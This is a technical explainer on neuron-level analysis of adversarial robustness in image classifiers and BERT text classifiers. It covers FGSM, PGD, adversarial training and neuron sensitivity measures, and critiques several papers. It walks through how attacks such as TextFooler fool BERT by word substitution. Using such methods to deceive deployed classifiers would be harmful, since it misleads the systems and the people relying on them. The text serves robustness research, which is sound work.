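# Neuron-level analysis of adversarial robustness and interpretability in image and text classifiers

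## Neurons, classifiers and adversarial attacks

Neuron-level analysis is the study of a neural network through its individual internal units. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical operations in successive layers, with settings, called weights, that are learned from training examples. A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and returns one label, such as "horse" or "negative review", from a fixed list. Classifiers can be right on nearly all ordinary inputs and still fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input. Researchers measure single units partly to find where in the network these failures arise, and partly to explain in human terms what the network computes, which is the aim of interpretability.

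### From an input to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, a larger collection, has 1,000 classes, and classifiers commonly take its images at 224 by 224 pixels.

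Most neuron studies of images use convolutional networks. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds the products. A simple function then typically replaces negative sums with zero. One filter's outputs across all positions form a new grid, called the filter's channel. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's channels. Near the end, the network condenses the channels into a single list of numbers, the last hidden vector h, often by averaging each channel over its positions.

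The final layer turns h into one score per class. These scores are the logits. In the notation of Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the logit for class c is

z_c = w_c · h

where w_c is a list of weights belonging to that class; many networks also add a constant. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total.

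In most image studies, a "neuron" is one channel of a convolutional layer. Its activation is the grid of values the channel outputs for an image, or a summary of that grid such as the average. ResNet-18, a small and popular convolutional network, computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from a hidden vector of only 512 numbers. Stevinson and colleagues use this to illustrate superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

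Text classifiers have different parts from image classifiers but end in the same way. Researchers usually study BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and adapt it to a task by training it further on labelled texts. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding vector, which is a list of numbers, for each one. Its layers then update every token's vector using information from the other tokens. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked the common "base" version, which has 12 layers and 768 hidden units, so each token has a vector of 768 numbers after every layer.

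BERT also places a special marker, CLS (short for "classification"), before the first token. Because CLS stands for no word, its vector can gather information about the whole text, and the final layer of a BERT classifier computes the logits from that vector. Text studies therefore usually measure the CLS vector. A neuron in these studies is one of the vector's 768 coordinates at a given layer, which makes 9,216 neurons over the 12 layers. Its activation is a single number for each text, whereas an image channel's activation is a grid of numbers. In the earlier layers, measuring only the CLS vector misses information that the other tokens' vectors carry and that later layers may still move into the CLS vector.

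### Adversarial examples and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier errs although the correct label has not changed. If f is the classifier, x the original input and δ the alteration, the attacker wants

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of that change. The two most common norms are L∞ and L2. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

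The usual L∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so on CIFAR-10 the attacker may change every number by up to eight steps. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The two norms permit very different changes, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and ε. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by the full L∞ limit produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. The L2 limit allows the attacker to change one number by half its range, which the L∞ limit rules out.

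The inequality above does not include the correct label, so researchers assume that a small enough ε leaves the label unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for most images at these budgets but much less reliable for text.

### Attacks on images

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, L. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. An attacker can use the same method to raise the loss, holding the weights fixed and changing the input instead. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each number in the input to raise the loss, and the rate at which the loss rises.

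The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, as large as the L∞ budget allows, using only the signs of the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where y is the correct label. Take a linear classifier with two pixels and two classes. Its logits are

z_cat = 2x₁ + x₂ and z_dog = x₁ + 3x₂.

The image x = (0.9, 0.4), whose correct label is "cat", has logits of 2.2 for "cat" and 2.1 for "dog", so the classifier is right by a margin of 0.1. For any image, this margin is x₁ − 2x₂. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ shrinks the margin and raises the loss, so the loss gradient has signs (−1, +1). With ε = 0.05, the attacked image is (0.85, 0.45). Its logits are 2.15 for "cat" and 2.20 for "dog", so the classifier now predicts "dog".

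The step reduced the margin by 0.15, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights in the margin, 0.05 × (1 + 2). Any ε above 0.1/3, or about 0.033, would have been enough. This sum is also much of the reason changes too small to notice can matter. If the classifier had 3,072 inputs with weights of the same average size, the same ε would move the margin by about 230. Real weights are smaller than that, but every additional input lets the attacker reduce the margin a little more.

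In a linear classifier the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so a single step is the best the attacker can do. A deep network bends, and a gradient taken at the clean image soon stops being a good guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For the L∞ norm, the projection clips each number to within ε of its original value. Implementations also keep the numbers in the valid range for an image and often start from a random point inside the budget. A single step of size ε from the clean image is FGSM. "PGD-20" and "PGD-100" are attacks of 20 and 100 steps.

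The Carlini–Wagner attack uses optimisation, originally to search for the smallest input change that raises a wrong class's logit above the correct class's.

Evaluations tend to combine several of these attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a typical combination of FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100, a 30-step Carlini–Wagner attack under the L∞ norm, and AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is now the common benchmark. Three of the attacks in AutoAttack use gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, is a "black-box" attack, which has access to the classifier's outputs but not its weights.

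### Attacks on text

None of these formulas carries over directly to text, because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount the way pixel values can. One workaround is to add a small change to the words' embedding vectors, which are continuous, so that PGD works as before. However, the altered vectors generally match no word in the vocabulary, so a real attacker couldn't type them as input. Such attacks can still be used to probe the network, but attacks that replace words are more realistic.

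TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, is among the best known. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It begins by deleting each word in turn and noting how far the probability of the correct label falls, which gives a ranking of the words by importance. If the deletion flips the prediction outright, the gain of the new label counts towards the score too. After discarding function words such as "the", the attack works down the ranking. For each word it

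- collects the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms;
- keeps those with the same part of speech;
- puts each into the sentence and keeps those for which a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, rates the new sentence as similar enough to the old one;
- picks, among the candidates that change the prediction, the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. If none changes it, the attack takes the candidate that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

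BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 90.9% to 13.6% after TextFooler replaced an average of 6.1% of the words. It fell from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews and from 94.2% to 12.5% on short AG News items, though the attack replaced 22% of the words in the news items. Jin and colleagues also asked people to judge samples of the attacked sentences, and reported that the sentences kept their meaning and that people still classified them correctly.

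Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran TextFooler and three similar attacks on BERT, using AG News and Yelp, and asked crowd workers whether individual word replacements preserved the meaning. For each attack, the workers rated 100 word pairs alone and another 100 within a short stretch of text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. TextFooler did best, but its replacements still averaged only 3.47 in context, with 24% scoring above 5 ("somewhat agree").

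A successful attack usually needs several word replacements, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every replacement preserved the meaning. If a share p of single replacements is acceptable and the judgements are independent, an attack with i replacements is valid with probability pⁱ. With p = 0.24, the probability is 24% for one replacement, about 6% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words each attack actually changed, they estimated that the share of successful attacks that were valid ranged from around 1% for the weakest of the four methods to about 4% for TextFooler.

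That figure is extrapolated from ratings of single words, since nobody rated the whole attacked texts. The extrapolation assumes that readers judge each word independently, which is false, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this error makes the attacks look better than they are, because a reader who sees several odd words is less likely to excuse any of them. They attribute the more favourable ratings in earlier work to the question raters were asked. People who compare two long documents that differ in a few words tend to call them similar without looking closely.

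However, replacing a word can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. If "slow" replaces "dull" in a hostile film review, the meaning shifts but the review is still hostile, and a classifier that now calls it positive has made a mistake. So some of the 96–99% may be real errors. The result still undermines the habit of treating a high success rate as a measure of BERT's fragility. Hauser and colleagues also required the other three attacks to choose replacements with at least a modest similarity to the original word (a cosine of 0.5 between word vectors). On AG News, the success rate of BERT-Attack, which takes its candidates from BERT itself, then fell from 79% to 21%, and that of PWWS, which uses dictionary synonyms, fell from 65% to 16%. This matters for neuron studies because, if an attack has changed what a text means, a neuron whose activation also changes may be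 responding correctly.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The standard defence is to train on the attacks. In ordinary training one looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean examples small. In adversarial training one looks for weights that make it small on the worst input within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

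In practice, a few PGD steps approximate the inner maximum. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, and estimated that this training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the surfaces that separate one predicted class from another around CIFAR-10 test images. After adversarial training, these boundaries were flatter and further from the images.

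The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, robust accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on the true figure, and weaker attacks tend to overestimate it more. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-101 scored 71.0% on clean ImageNet images, 46.5% under PGD-100 and 42.2% under AutoAttack. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

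*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models that the leaderboard listed in July 2026. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) produced the top entry on each of the leaderboard's main tracks by damping the variation of activations around the mean in models that were already adversarially trained. The table also includes a stronger ImageNet result from outside the leaderboard, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which trained a network of a billion weights on more than a billion web images.

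| Dataset | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Source of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Amini and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | Amini and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Amini and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

The newest leaderboard entry Bunzel found dates from 2024, so these records have stood for some time. The best listed model still misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack, whereas ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of the clean images right. Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel reports an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both under the L∞ budget, compared with ordinary training of the same or a closely related architecture.

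Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, however large the model and dataset became. They then showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model, and estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly one attacked image in ten. The human study was small, so the exact share is uncertain. Hauser and colleagues found the same problem on a far larger scale in text, where changes within the attack budget can also make the original label wrong.

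High robust accuracy doesn't imply that a classifier classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images designed to make a given classifier disagree with another, that classifier matched an individual person's choice about half the time, which is chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice at least 85% of the time. These images were deliberately hard for the classifiers involved. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the images, matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, still below the 81.3% agreement between one person and another.

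In most neuron studies, the researcher records a classifier's activations on clean inputs, attacks the classifier, records the activations again and compares the two sets. The researcher uses the comparison to rank the neurons, then intervenes on the top-ranked ones, for example by setting their activations to zero, to see whether the predictions change.

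## How much each neuron's activation changes under attack

A robust classifier should process two nearly identical images in nearly the same way at every layer, so the neurons whose activations change most between a clean image and its attacked version may contribute to a classifier's vulnerability. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a measurement and tested it on image classifiers in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*.

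### Activation sensitivity and the sensitivity ratio

Let F(x) be the grid of values that a channel outputs for an image x, and let d be the number of values in the grid. Given N clean images xᵢ and their attacked versions xᵢ′, the channel's activation sensitivity is

σ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁ / d

where the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. So σ is the average amount by which the attack moves one value in the grid. Zhang and colleagues, who call this "neuron sensitivity", rank the neurons within each layer by σ and usually treat the top 10% as the sensitive ones.

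Typical activations are much larger in some layers than in others. To compare layers, Zhang and colleagues therefore use a relative version, the sensitivity ratio:

r = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁ / ‖F(xᵢ)‖₁

Here are both measures for two channels with four values each and a single pair of images:

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation | (0, 1, 2, 1) | (10, 12, 8, 10) |
| Attacked activation | (1, 1, 4, 0) | (12, 12, 10, 10) |
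| Total absolute change | 1 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| Activation sensitivity | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Total clean activation | 4 | 40 |
| Sensitivity ratio | 4/4 = 1 | 4/40 = 0.1 |

The sensitivities are equal, but the attack changed channel A's output by as much as its clean value and channel B's by only a tenth of its clean value. Both formulas use absolute values, so a rise at one position doesn't cancel a fall at another. However, they also discard the direction of the change, which matters.

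### Sensitive neurons and the wrong class

A neuron's activation can change a lot under attack without contributing to the error. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues used a targeted version of PGD, in which the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. They attacked VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes. They then looked at the last hidden vector, where a neuron's contribution to the wrong class y is simply its activation on the attacked image times its weight for that class, h′ₘ · w_{y,m}.

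For each target class, they ranked the neurons by sensitivity and by contribution, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 on CIFAR-10, averaging 0.428, and exceeded 0.40 for more than half of the classes on ImageNet. They also compared the top of each ranking using an edit-distance score, which averaged 0.554 on CIFAR-10. That average is hard to interpret because the formula, as printed, gives any two lists of equal length a score of at least 0.5, even if they share no neurons, yet some of the reported scores are lower.

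Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensitive neurons contribute most to the misclassification. The correlation of 0.428 is not strong enough to support this claim, because its square is 0.18, which means that one ranking accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Some of the agreement also arises because both quantities include the attacked activation h′ₘ, so a neuron that the attack strongly activates will tend to score high on both.

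At this layer one can do better than a correlation. The logits are weighted sums, so the attack's effect on the gap between the wrong class and the right one splits exactly into one term per neuron:

change in (z_wrong − z_right) = Σₘ (h′ₘ − hₘ) · (w_{wrong,m} − w_{right,m})

A neuron pushes the classifier towards the wrong class only if its activation rises and its weight for that class is larger than its weight for the true class, or if its activation falls and its weight for the true class is larger. Sensitivity measures only the size of the activation change. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) gives evidence that much of the information is in the direction of the change. Successful PGD attacks lowered the activations of the neurons most important to the true class and raised those of the neurons most important to the predicted class, with little effect on the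 rest. Failed attacks lowered the activations of all neurons, so they can also produce high sensitivity.

Zhang and colleagues next asked whether attacks aimed at different classes affect the same neurons. They made targeted attacks for ten classes on each dataset and compared the ten lists of sensitive neurons layer by layer. The lists were similar in early layers and differed a lot in late ones. They attribute this to early layers detecting edges and textures that all classes share, while late layers represent particular classes. If the lists were the same length in every layer, some of the greater pairwise overlap in early layers is due to chance, because VGG-16 has 64 channels in its first layer and 512 in its last. But a neuron would almost never appear on all ten lists by chance, and the overlap across all ten showed the same pattern. A more serious possibility is that some early channels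 top the list for every target because their activations are large.

They also multiplied the activations of the 10% most sensitive neurons in VGG-16 by a factor β. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of other neurons chosen at random, averaging the results over three draws. At β = 0.95, both versions had similar accuracy on clean images, but the version with scaled-down sensitive neurons did slightly better under attack. At around β = 0.7, that version could no longer classify even clean images, while the comparison version still could.

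This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the classifier depends on these neurons. But it also depends on them for ordinary classification, so they are not a separate weak part that one could remove. The comparison with random neurons also doesn't control for activation size. Channels with large activations tend to have a large σ, and cutting a large activation by 30% removes more from the next layer's input than cutting a small one by 30%. A better comparison group would have equally large activations and low sensitivity.

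### Standard and adversarially trained networks

If activation changes cause adversarial errors, adversarial training should reduce those changes. Zhang and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once with PGD-based adversarial training. The standard network classified 91.1% of clean images correctly and 0.1% under PGD with ε = 8/255, compared with 85.1% and 37.2% for the adversarially trained network. The table gives the average sensitivity ratio in the last four convolutional layers and the values after the last layer's ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

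| Layer | Standard, ε = 1/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 | Adversarially trained, ε = 1/255 | Adversarially trained, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| conv11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| conv12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| conv13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| conv13 after ReLU | 7.36 | 15.83 | 0.82 | 8.24 |

Under PGD, the ratio of total activation change to total clean activation grows from layer to layer in the standard network, reaching nearly 2 at conv13. The ratio grows more slowly in the adversarially trained network and is about a third as large at conv13. Under random Gaussian noise, the standard network's ratio peaks at the third layer, drops, and then climbs again, so the layer-by-layer growth under PGD doesn't occur with every disturbance.

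Part of the contrast between the networks is true almost by definition, though, because the last hidden vector has to change whenever the prediction does. PGD changed nearly every prediction of the standard network and far fewer of the other network's. The late layers should change less in any classifier that gets more images right under attack, whatever made it robust. The early layers are more informative, and Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training lowered sensitivity there too.

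When the attack budget ε increases from 1/255 to 8/255, the ratio at conv13 rises by a factor of 1.7 in the standard network and 6 in the adversarially trained one. The paper suggests that the rise is smaller in the standard network because its intermediate layers filter out some of the noise. But this network's accuracy has already fallen to 2.5% at ε = 4/255. The rise may also be smaller because a larger budget changes the late layers little once they represent the wrong class.

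### Rescaling and silent neurons

A neuron's sensitivity σ can change without any change in the classifier's outputs, which is a problem for reading σ as a property of the classifier. For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of one neuron in a ReLU network by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, its sensitivity is multiplied by c, but the next layer receives the same input as before. Every logit therefore stays the same for every image, clean or attacked, and so does the classifier's robustness.

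With c = 10, channel A goes from (0, 10, 20, 10) to (10, 10, 40, 0) and its sensitivity rises from 1 to 10. Choosing c could move any neuron that responds to the attack to the top or bottom of its layer's ranking without changing any predictions. Training also leaves neurons with different scales, for reasons that may have nothing to do with attacks, so a ranking by σ partly reflects the size of the activations. Comparing σ between two networks is even riskier, because one network may just have smaller activations.

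The sensitivity ratio fixes this, since c multiplies both the change and the clean activation and cancels out. But the ratio becomes huge for neurons whose activation on the clean image is close to zero. This is probably why the values in the table jump after the ReLU. A ReLU can't increase the difference between two numbers, since |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| is never more than |a − b|, but it can remove most of the clean activation that the ratio divides by. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude from the jump that ReLU layers amplify the error and convolutional layers reduce it.

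Suppose the attack moves a channel's values before the ReLU from (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) to (−0.5, 0.5, −1, 0.1). The total change is 2 and the total clean activation is 3.1, so the ratio is about 0.65. After the ReLU, the channel goes from (0, 0, 0, 0.1) to (0, 0.5, 0, 0.1). The total change drops to 0.5, but the total clean activation drops to 0.1, so the ratio rises to 5. If the clean activations are all zero, the ratio is undefined. Since the formula averages the ratios of separate images, a few images on which the neuron's activation is close to zero can dominate the result. Dividing the average change by the average clean activation would still cancel c and be much steadier.

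*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) included activation sensitivity among 23 measures for judging classifiers and defences. It tested TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES was 36.7% accurate under an L∞ PGD attack, against 35.1% for ordinary PGD-based adversarial training. Guo and colleagues report that TRADES does poorly on activation sensitivity given its high ranking on accuracy under attack, and they treat this as a weakness that accuracy alone would hide. It could equally be a weakness of the measure, because the formula doesn't put the networks on a common scale.

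Guo and colleagues also introduced "neuron uncertainty", which is the variance of a neuron's output, averaged over images:

U = (1/n) Σᵢ variance(F(xᵢ))

An ordinary network gives one grid of values per channel for each image, so the variance must be taken over the positions in the grid. Under attack, it rises from 0.5 to 2.25 for channel A and falls from 2 to 1 for channel B. The name comes from an analogy with measuring a model's uncertainty by how much its predictions vary. The analogy is loose, because a channel that responds strongly to a wheel in one corner of the image and to nothing else has a high variance even though its response isn't uncertain. The measure also depends on scale more than σ does, since multiplying a neuron's output by c multiplies its variance by c².

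### Weighing the change by its effect

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* that sorting neurons by their change in activation is not enough, because it doesn't show what in the image the change relates to. They built an interactive tool that ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by "vulnerability" in two ways.

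One ranking method first measures which parts of the image are most vulnerable to the attack. It copies a small patch of the attacked image into the clean image, runs the classifier, and records how much the probability of the true class falls and how much that of the wrong class rises. Repeating this across the image gives a "vulnerability map" for each of the two effects. A neuron ranks high if the image region where its activation is strong overlaps closely with the most vulnerable parts of the map. The overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

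The other ranking uses activation times weight, the same product as in Zhang and colleagues' test of contribution. For each neuron, the program computes one confidence interval of this product for the true class and another for the wrong class. It ranks neurons by the gap between the two intervals, which is zero if they overlap. This ranking accounts for each neuron's effect on the logits, and rescaling doesn't affect it because c cancels in the product. But the two classes have different weights, so a gap can partly reflect those weights rather than any change in activation.

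Li and colleagues tried the tool on a ResNet-18 that classified 8,200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Seven steps of PGD with ε = 8/255 caused it to misclassify all 8,200. Among images of planes that the network classified as cars after the attack, neurons 476 and 214 had the largest gaps. On the clean planes, neuron 476 was active around the wheels and neuron 214 was inactive. After the attack, neuron 476 became inactive and neuron 214 became active around the same wheels. For cars misclassified as planes, the two neurons' roles were reversed. This fits the pattern of true-class neurons becoming less active and wrong-class neurons becoming more active, and adds a plausible account of what the neurons detect.

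Their other main example is less convincing. For a cat that the network misclassified as a dog, they picked neuron 403 from near the top of the image-based ranking. Its activation times weight hardly changed, but its region of strong activation moved from the cat's face to its feet. They infer that the attack made the neuron capture a feature of dogs. In this network, though, the next step averages each channel over all positions, so moving a peak without changing the average has no effect on the logits. The attack did affect the neuron, but the shift did not cause the wrong answer by this route. Activation sensitivity would still detect such a shift. For example, a channel going from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 4) has σ = 2 even though its average is unchanged.

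The tool also groups neurons with similar regions. On one image of a plane, 95 of the 512 neurons, nearly a fifth of the layer, formed a cluster with no region of strong activation. A sensitivity ratio would be unstable for these neurons.

Li and colleagues evaluated the tool by guiding two specialists in adversarial attacks through the prepared examples for about 90 minutes each. Both liked it, and one said the wheel example suggested retraining the network with the wheels masked. This is evidence that the displays help experts, but not that the rankings identify the right neurons. One of the specialists asked whether another attack, such as FGSM, would produce a different ranking, but guessed that the differences would be small. Li and colleagues left the comparison for later work. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, since changing only the target class reordered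 the late layers.

### Steady growth or a few large jumps

Zhang and colleagues' averages suggest that the disturbance builds up gradually. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, found a more abrupt pattern in individual images. They divided the squared change in each layer by the number of values in the layer, then computed the factor by which this figure grew from one layer to the next. They did the same with harmless changes (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise) and used the results to set an upper bound for normal growth at each step.

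Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, an average of 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the bound at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. In the attacked images, the step with the largest growth factor accounted for about 70% of the sum of the growth factors across all steps.

The two findings are compatible. If the jump comes at different layers for different images, averaging over images would smooth it into a steady rise. The 70% figure still has the scale problem, because multiplying all of a layer's values by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c makes one growth factor larger and the following one smaller without altering the classifier. This rescaling doesn't affect the comparison with harmless changes, because it changes the growth factors for both equally. But that comparison is biased in another way. A crop or a flip alters the pixels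 far more than an attack does, so the change has less room to grow in relative terms. Random noise of the same size as the attack would be the fairest comparison.

The effect of an attack also grows in the later layers of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as BERT processes tokens. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 clean images with their attacked versions in ViT-B, a transformer with 12 layers and a CLS vector like BERT's. The clean and attacked CLS vectors pointed in nearly the same direction in layers 0 to 2, drifted apart in layers 3 to 8, and separated sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the attacked vector came to resemble that of the target class. This resemblance is unsurprising because the attack adjusts the image until its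 final representation matches that of a chosen target image.

Islam and colleagues also scored the importance of individual neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient. They then compared the top 2% of neurons for the clean image with the top 2% for the attacked image. The share of neurons that appeared only in the attacked image's list was low in the first layers, peaked at 60–70% in the late layers, and fell sharply at the very end. The parts of each layer that process every patch separately were affected earlier and more strongly than the attention parts, which exchange information between patches. These figures are hard to judge without a baseline, because a harmless change to the image might also replace a large part of such a short list.

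### Activation changes in text

With text, it is also difficult to decide which activations to compare. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, altered 300 passages in several ways and measured how GPT-2's hidden layers responded. GPT-2 is a language model that predicts the next token, not a classifier, but its layers are built much like BERT's. A typo or a replaced word can split into a different number of tokens, so the fiftieth vector of the altered text may belong to a different word from the fiftieth vector of the original. Part of the measured change then comes from this misalignment. Replacing one token with exactly one other avoids the problem, as does measuring only BERT's CLS vector, since every text has exactly one.

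Chan and colleagues also ran a matched comparison, which most of the image studies lack. They altered some of the tokens in each passage with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. As a control, they replaced the tokens at the same positions with random ones. HotFlip disturbed GPT-2's hidden layers more than the random tokens did, so the extra disturbance comes from the choice of tokens, not the amount of text changed. For these comparisons they removed the five most variable coordinates in each layer, because a few neurons with very large values can dominate the result.

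Different measures of damage did not agree well, even for the outputs. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens or whole words in a passage at random, the text GPT-2 then generated changed by about the same amount in both cases (0.58 for tokens and 0.57 for words, on a scale from 0 to 1). But the average negative log-likelihood per token rose from 3.9 for clean text to 8.6 with tokens replaced, 7.4 with words replaced and 5.4 with synonyms.

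A large change doesn't necessarily mean a model is fragile, either. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) measured how far small typing errors turned the hidden vectors of several language models away from their direction on clean text. At the final layer, the change was roughly five times as large in Llama-3-8B as in the smaller Phi-3.5. Yet when errors were added to math problems that each model could solve without them, Llama-3-8B still got 87–90% right, while Phi-3.5 got only 60–72%.

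They then tested whether the layers that change most cause the failures. For problems that a model solved only without the errors, they reran the altered text with one layer's activations replaced by those from the clean run, and checked whether the right answer came back. In the two models where this procedure worked reliably, the layers that changed most tended to be those where restoring the clean activations helped least, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the change kept growing towards the output, while restoration worked best in roughly the first eight layers. A small disturbance in an early layer can cause a large one in a later layer, so the layer that changes most may not be where the failure starts.

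The correlations are less certain than they look because neighbouring layers behave so similarly that Labiosa and colleagues estimate only three to five effectively independent observations per model. Their study also concerns accidental errors in whole layers, not deliberate attacks on single neurons. It still contradicts the assumption behind ranking by activation sensitivity, which is that failures start where activations change most.

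## How far one neuron must be pushed to change the prediction

In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) leave the image unchanged and look for the smallest change to one neuron's output that alters the predicted class. The size of that change is the neuron's Δ-value for the image, and a low value means the neuron is sensitive. Unlike activation sensitivity, which measures how much an attack changes each neuron's output, the Δ-value is computed without an attack, so it doesn't depend on a norm or a perturbation budget.

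### The formula for the last hidden layer

Δ-values are easy to compute in the last hidden layer, because each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's neurons. Adding δ to neuron i changes the logit of every class by δ times the neuron's weight for that class. Let y be the predicted class and c any other class. The two classes tie when

z_y + δ · w_{y,i} = z_c + δ · w_{c,i}

and solving for δ gives

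δ = (z_y − z_c) / (w_{c,i} − w_{y,i}).

The numerator is the score gap between the two classes, and the denominator is the difference between the neuron's weights for them. Suppose the gap is 2 and the neuron's weights are 1.0 for class c and 0.2 for class y. The weights differ by 0.8, so δ = 2/0.8 = 2.5. Raising the neuron's activation by 2.5 adds 2.5 to the logit of c and 0.5 to the logit of y, which closes the gap. If the weights were 0.3 and 0.2, the activation would have to rise by 2/0.1 = 20.

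With more than two classes, the Δ-value comes from the class that requires the smallest change, which may not be the runner-up. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 2 and "truck" by 4, and the neuron's weight is 0.1 higher for "dog" than for "cat" and 0.8 higher for "truck" than for "cat". Switching to "dog" would require a change of 2/0.1 = 20, but switching to "truck" requires only 4/0.8 = 5, so the Δ-value is 5 and the new prediction is "truck".

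If the neuron has a smaller weight for class c than for class y, δ is negative and the activation has to fall. After a ReLU it can't fall below zero, so an activation of 1 can't change by −2.5. The code that Suri (2020) released with the paper assumes non-negative activations for this reason.

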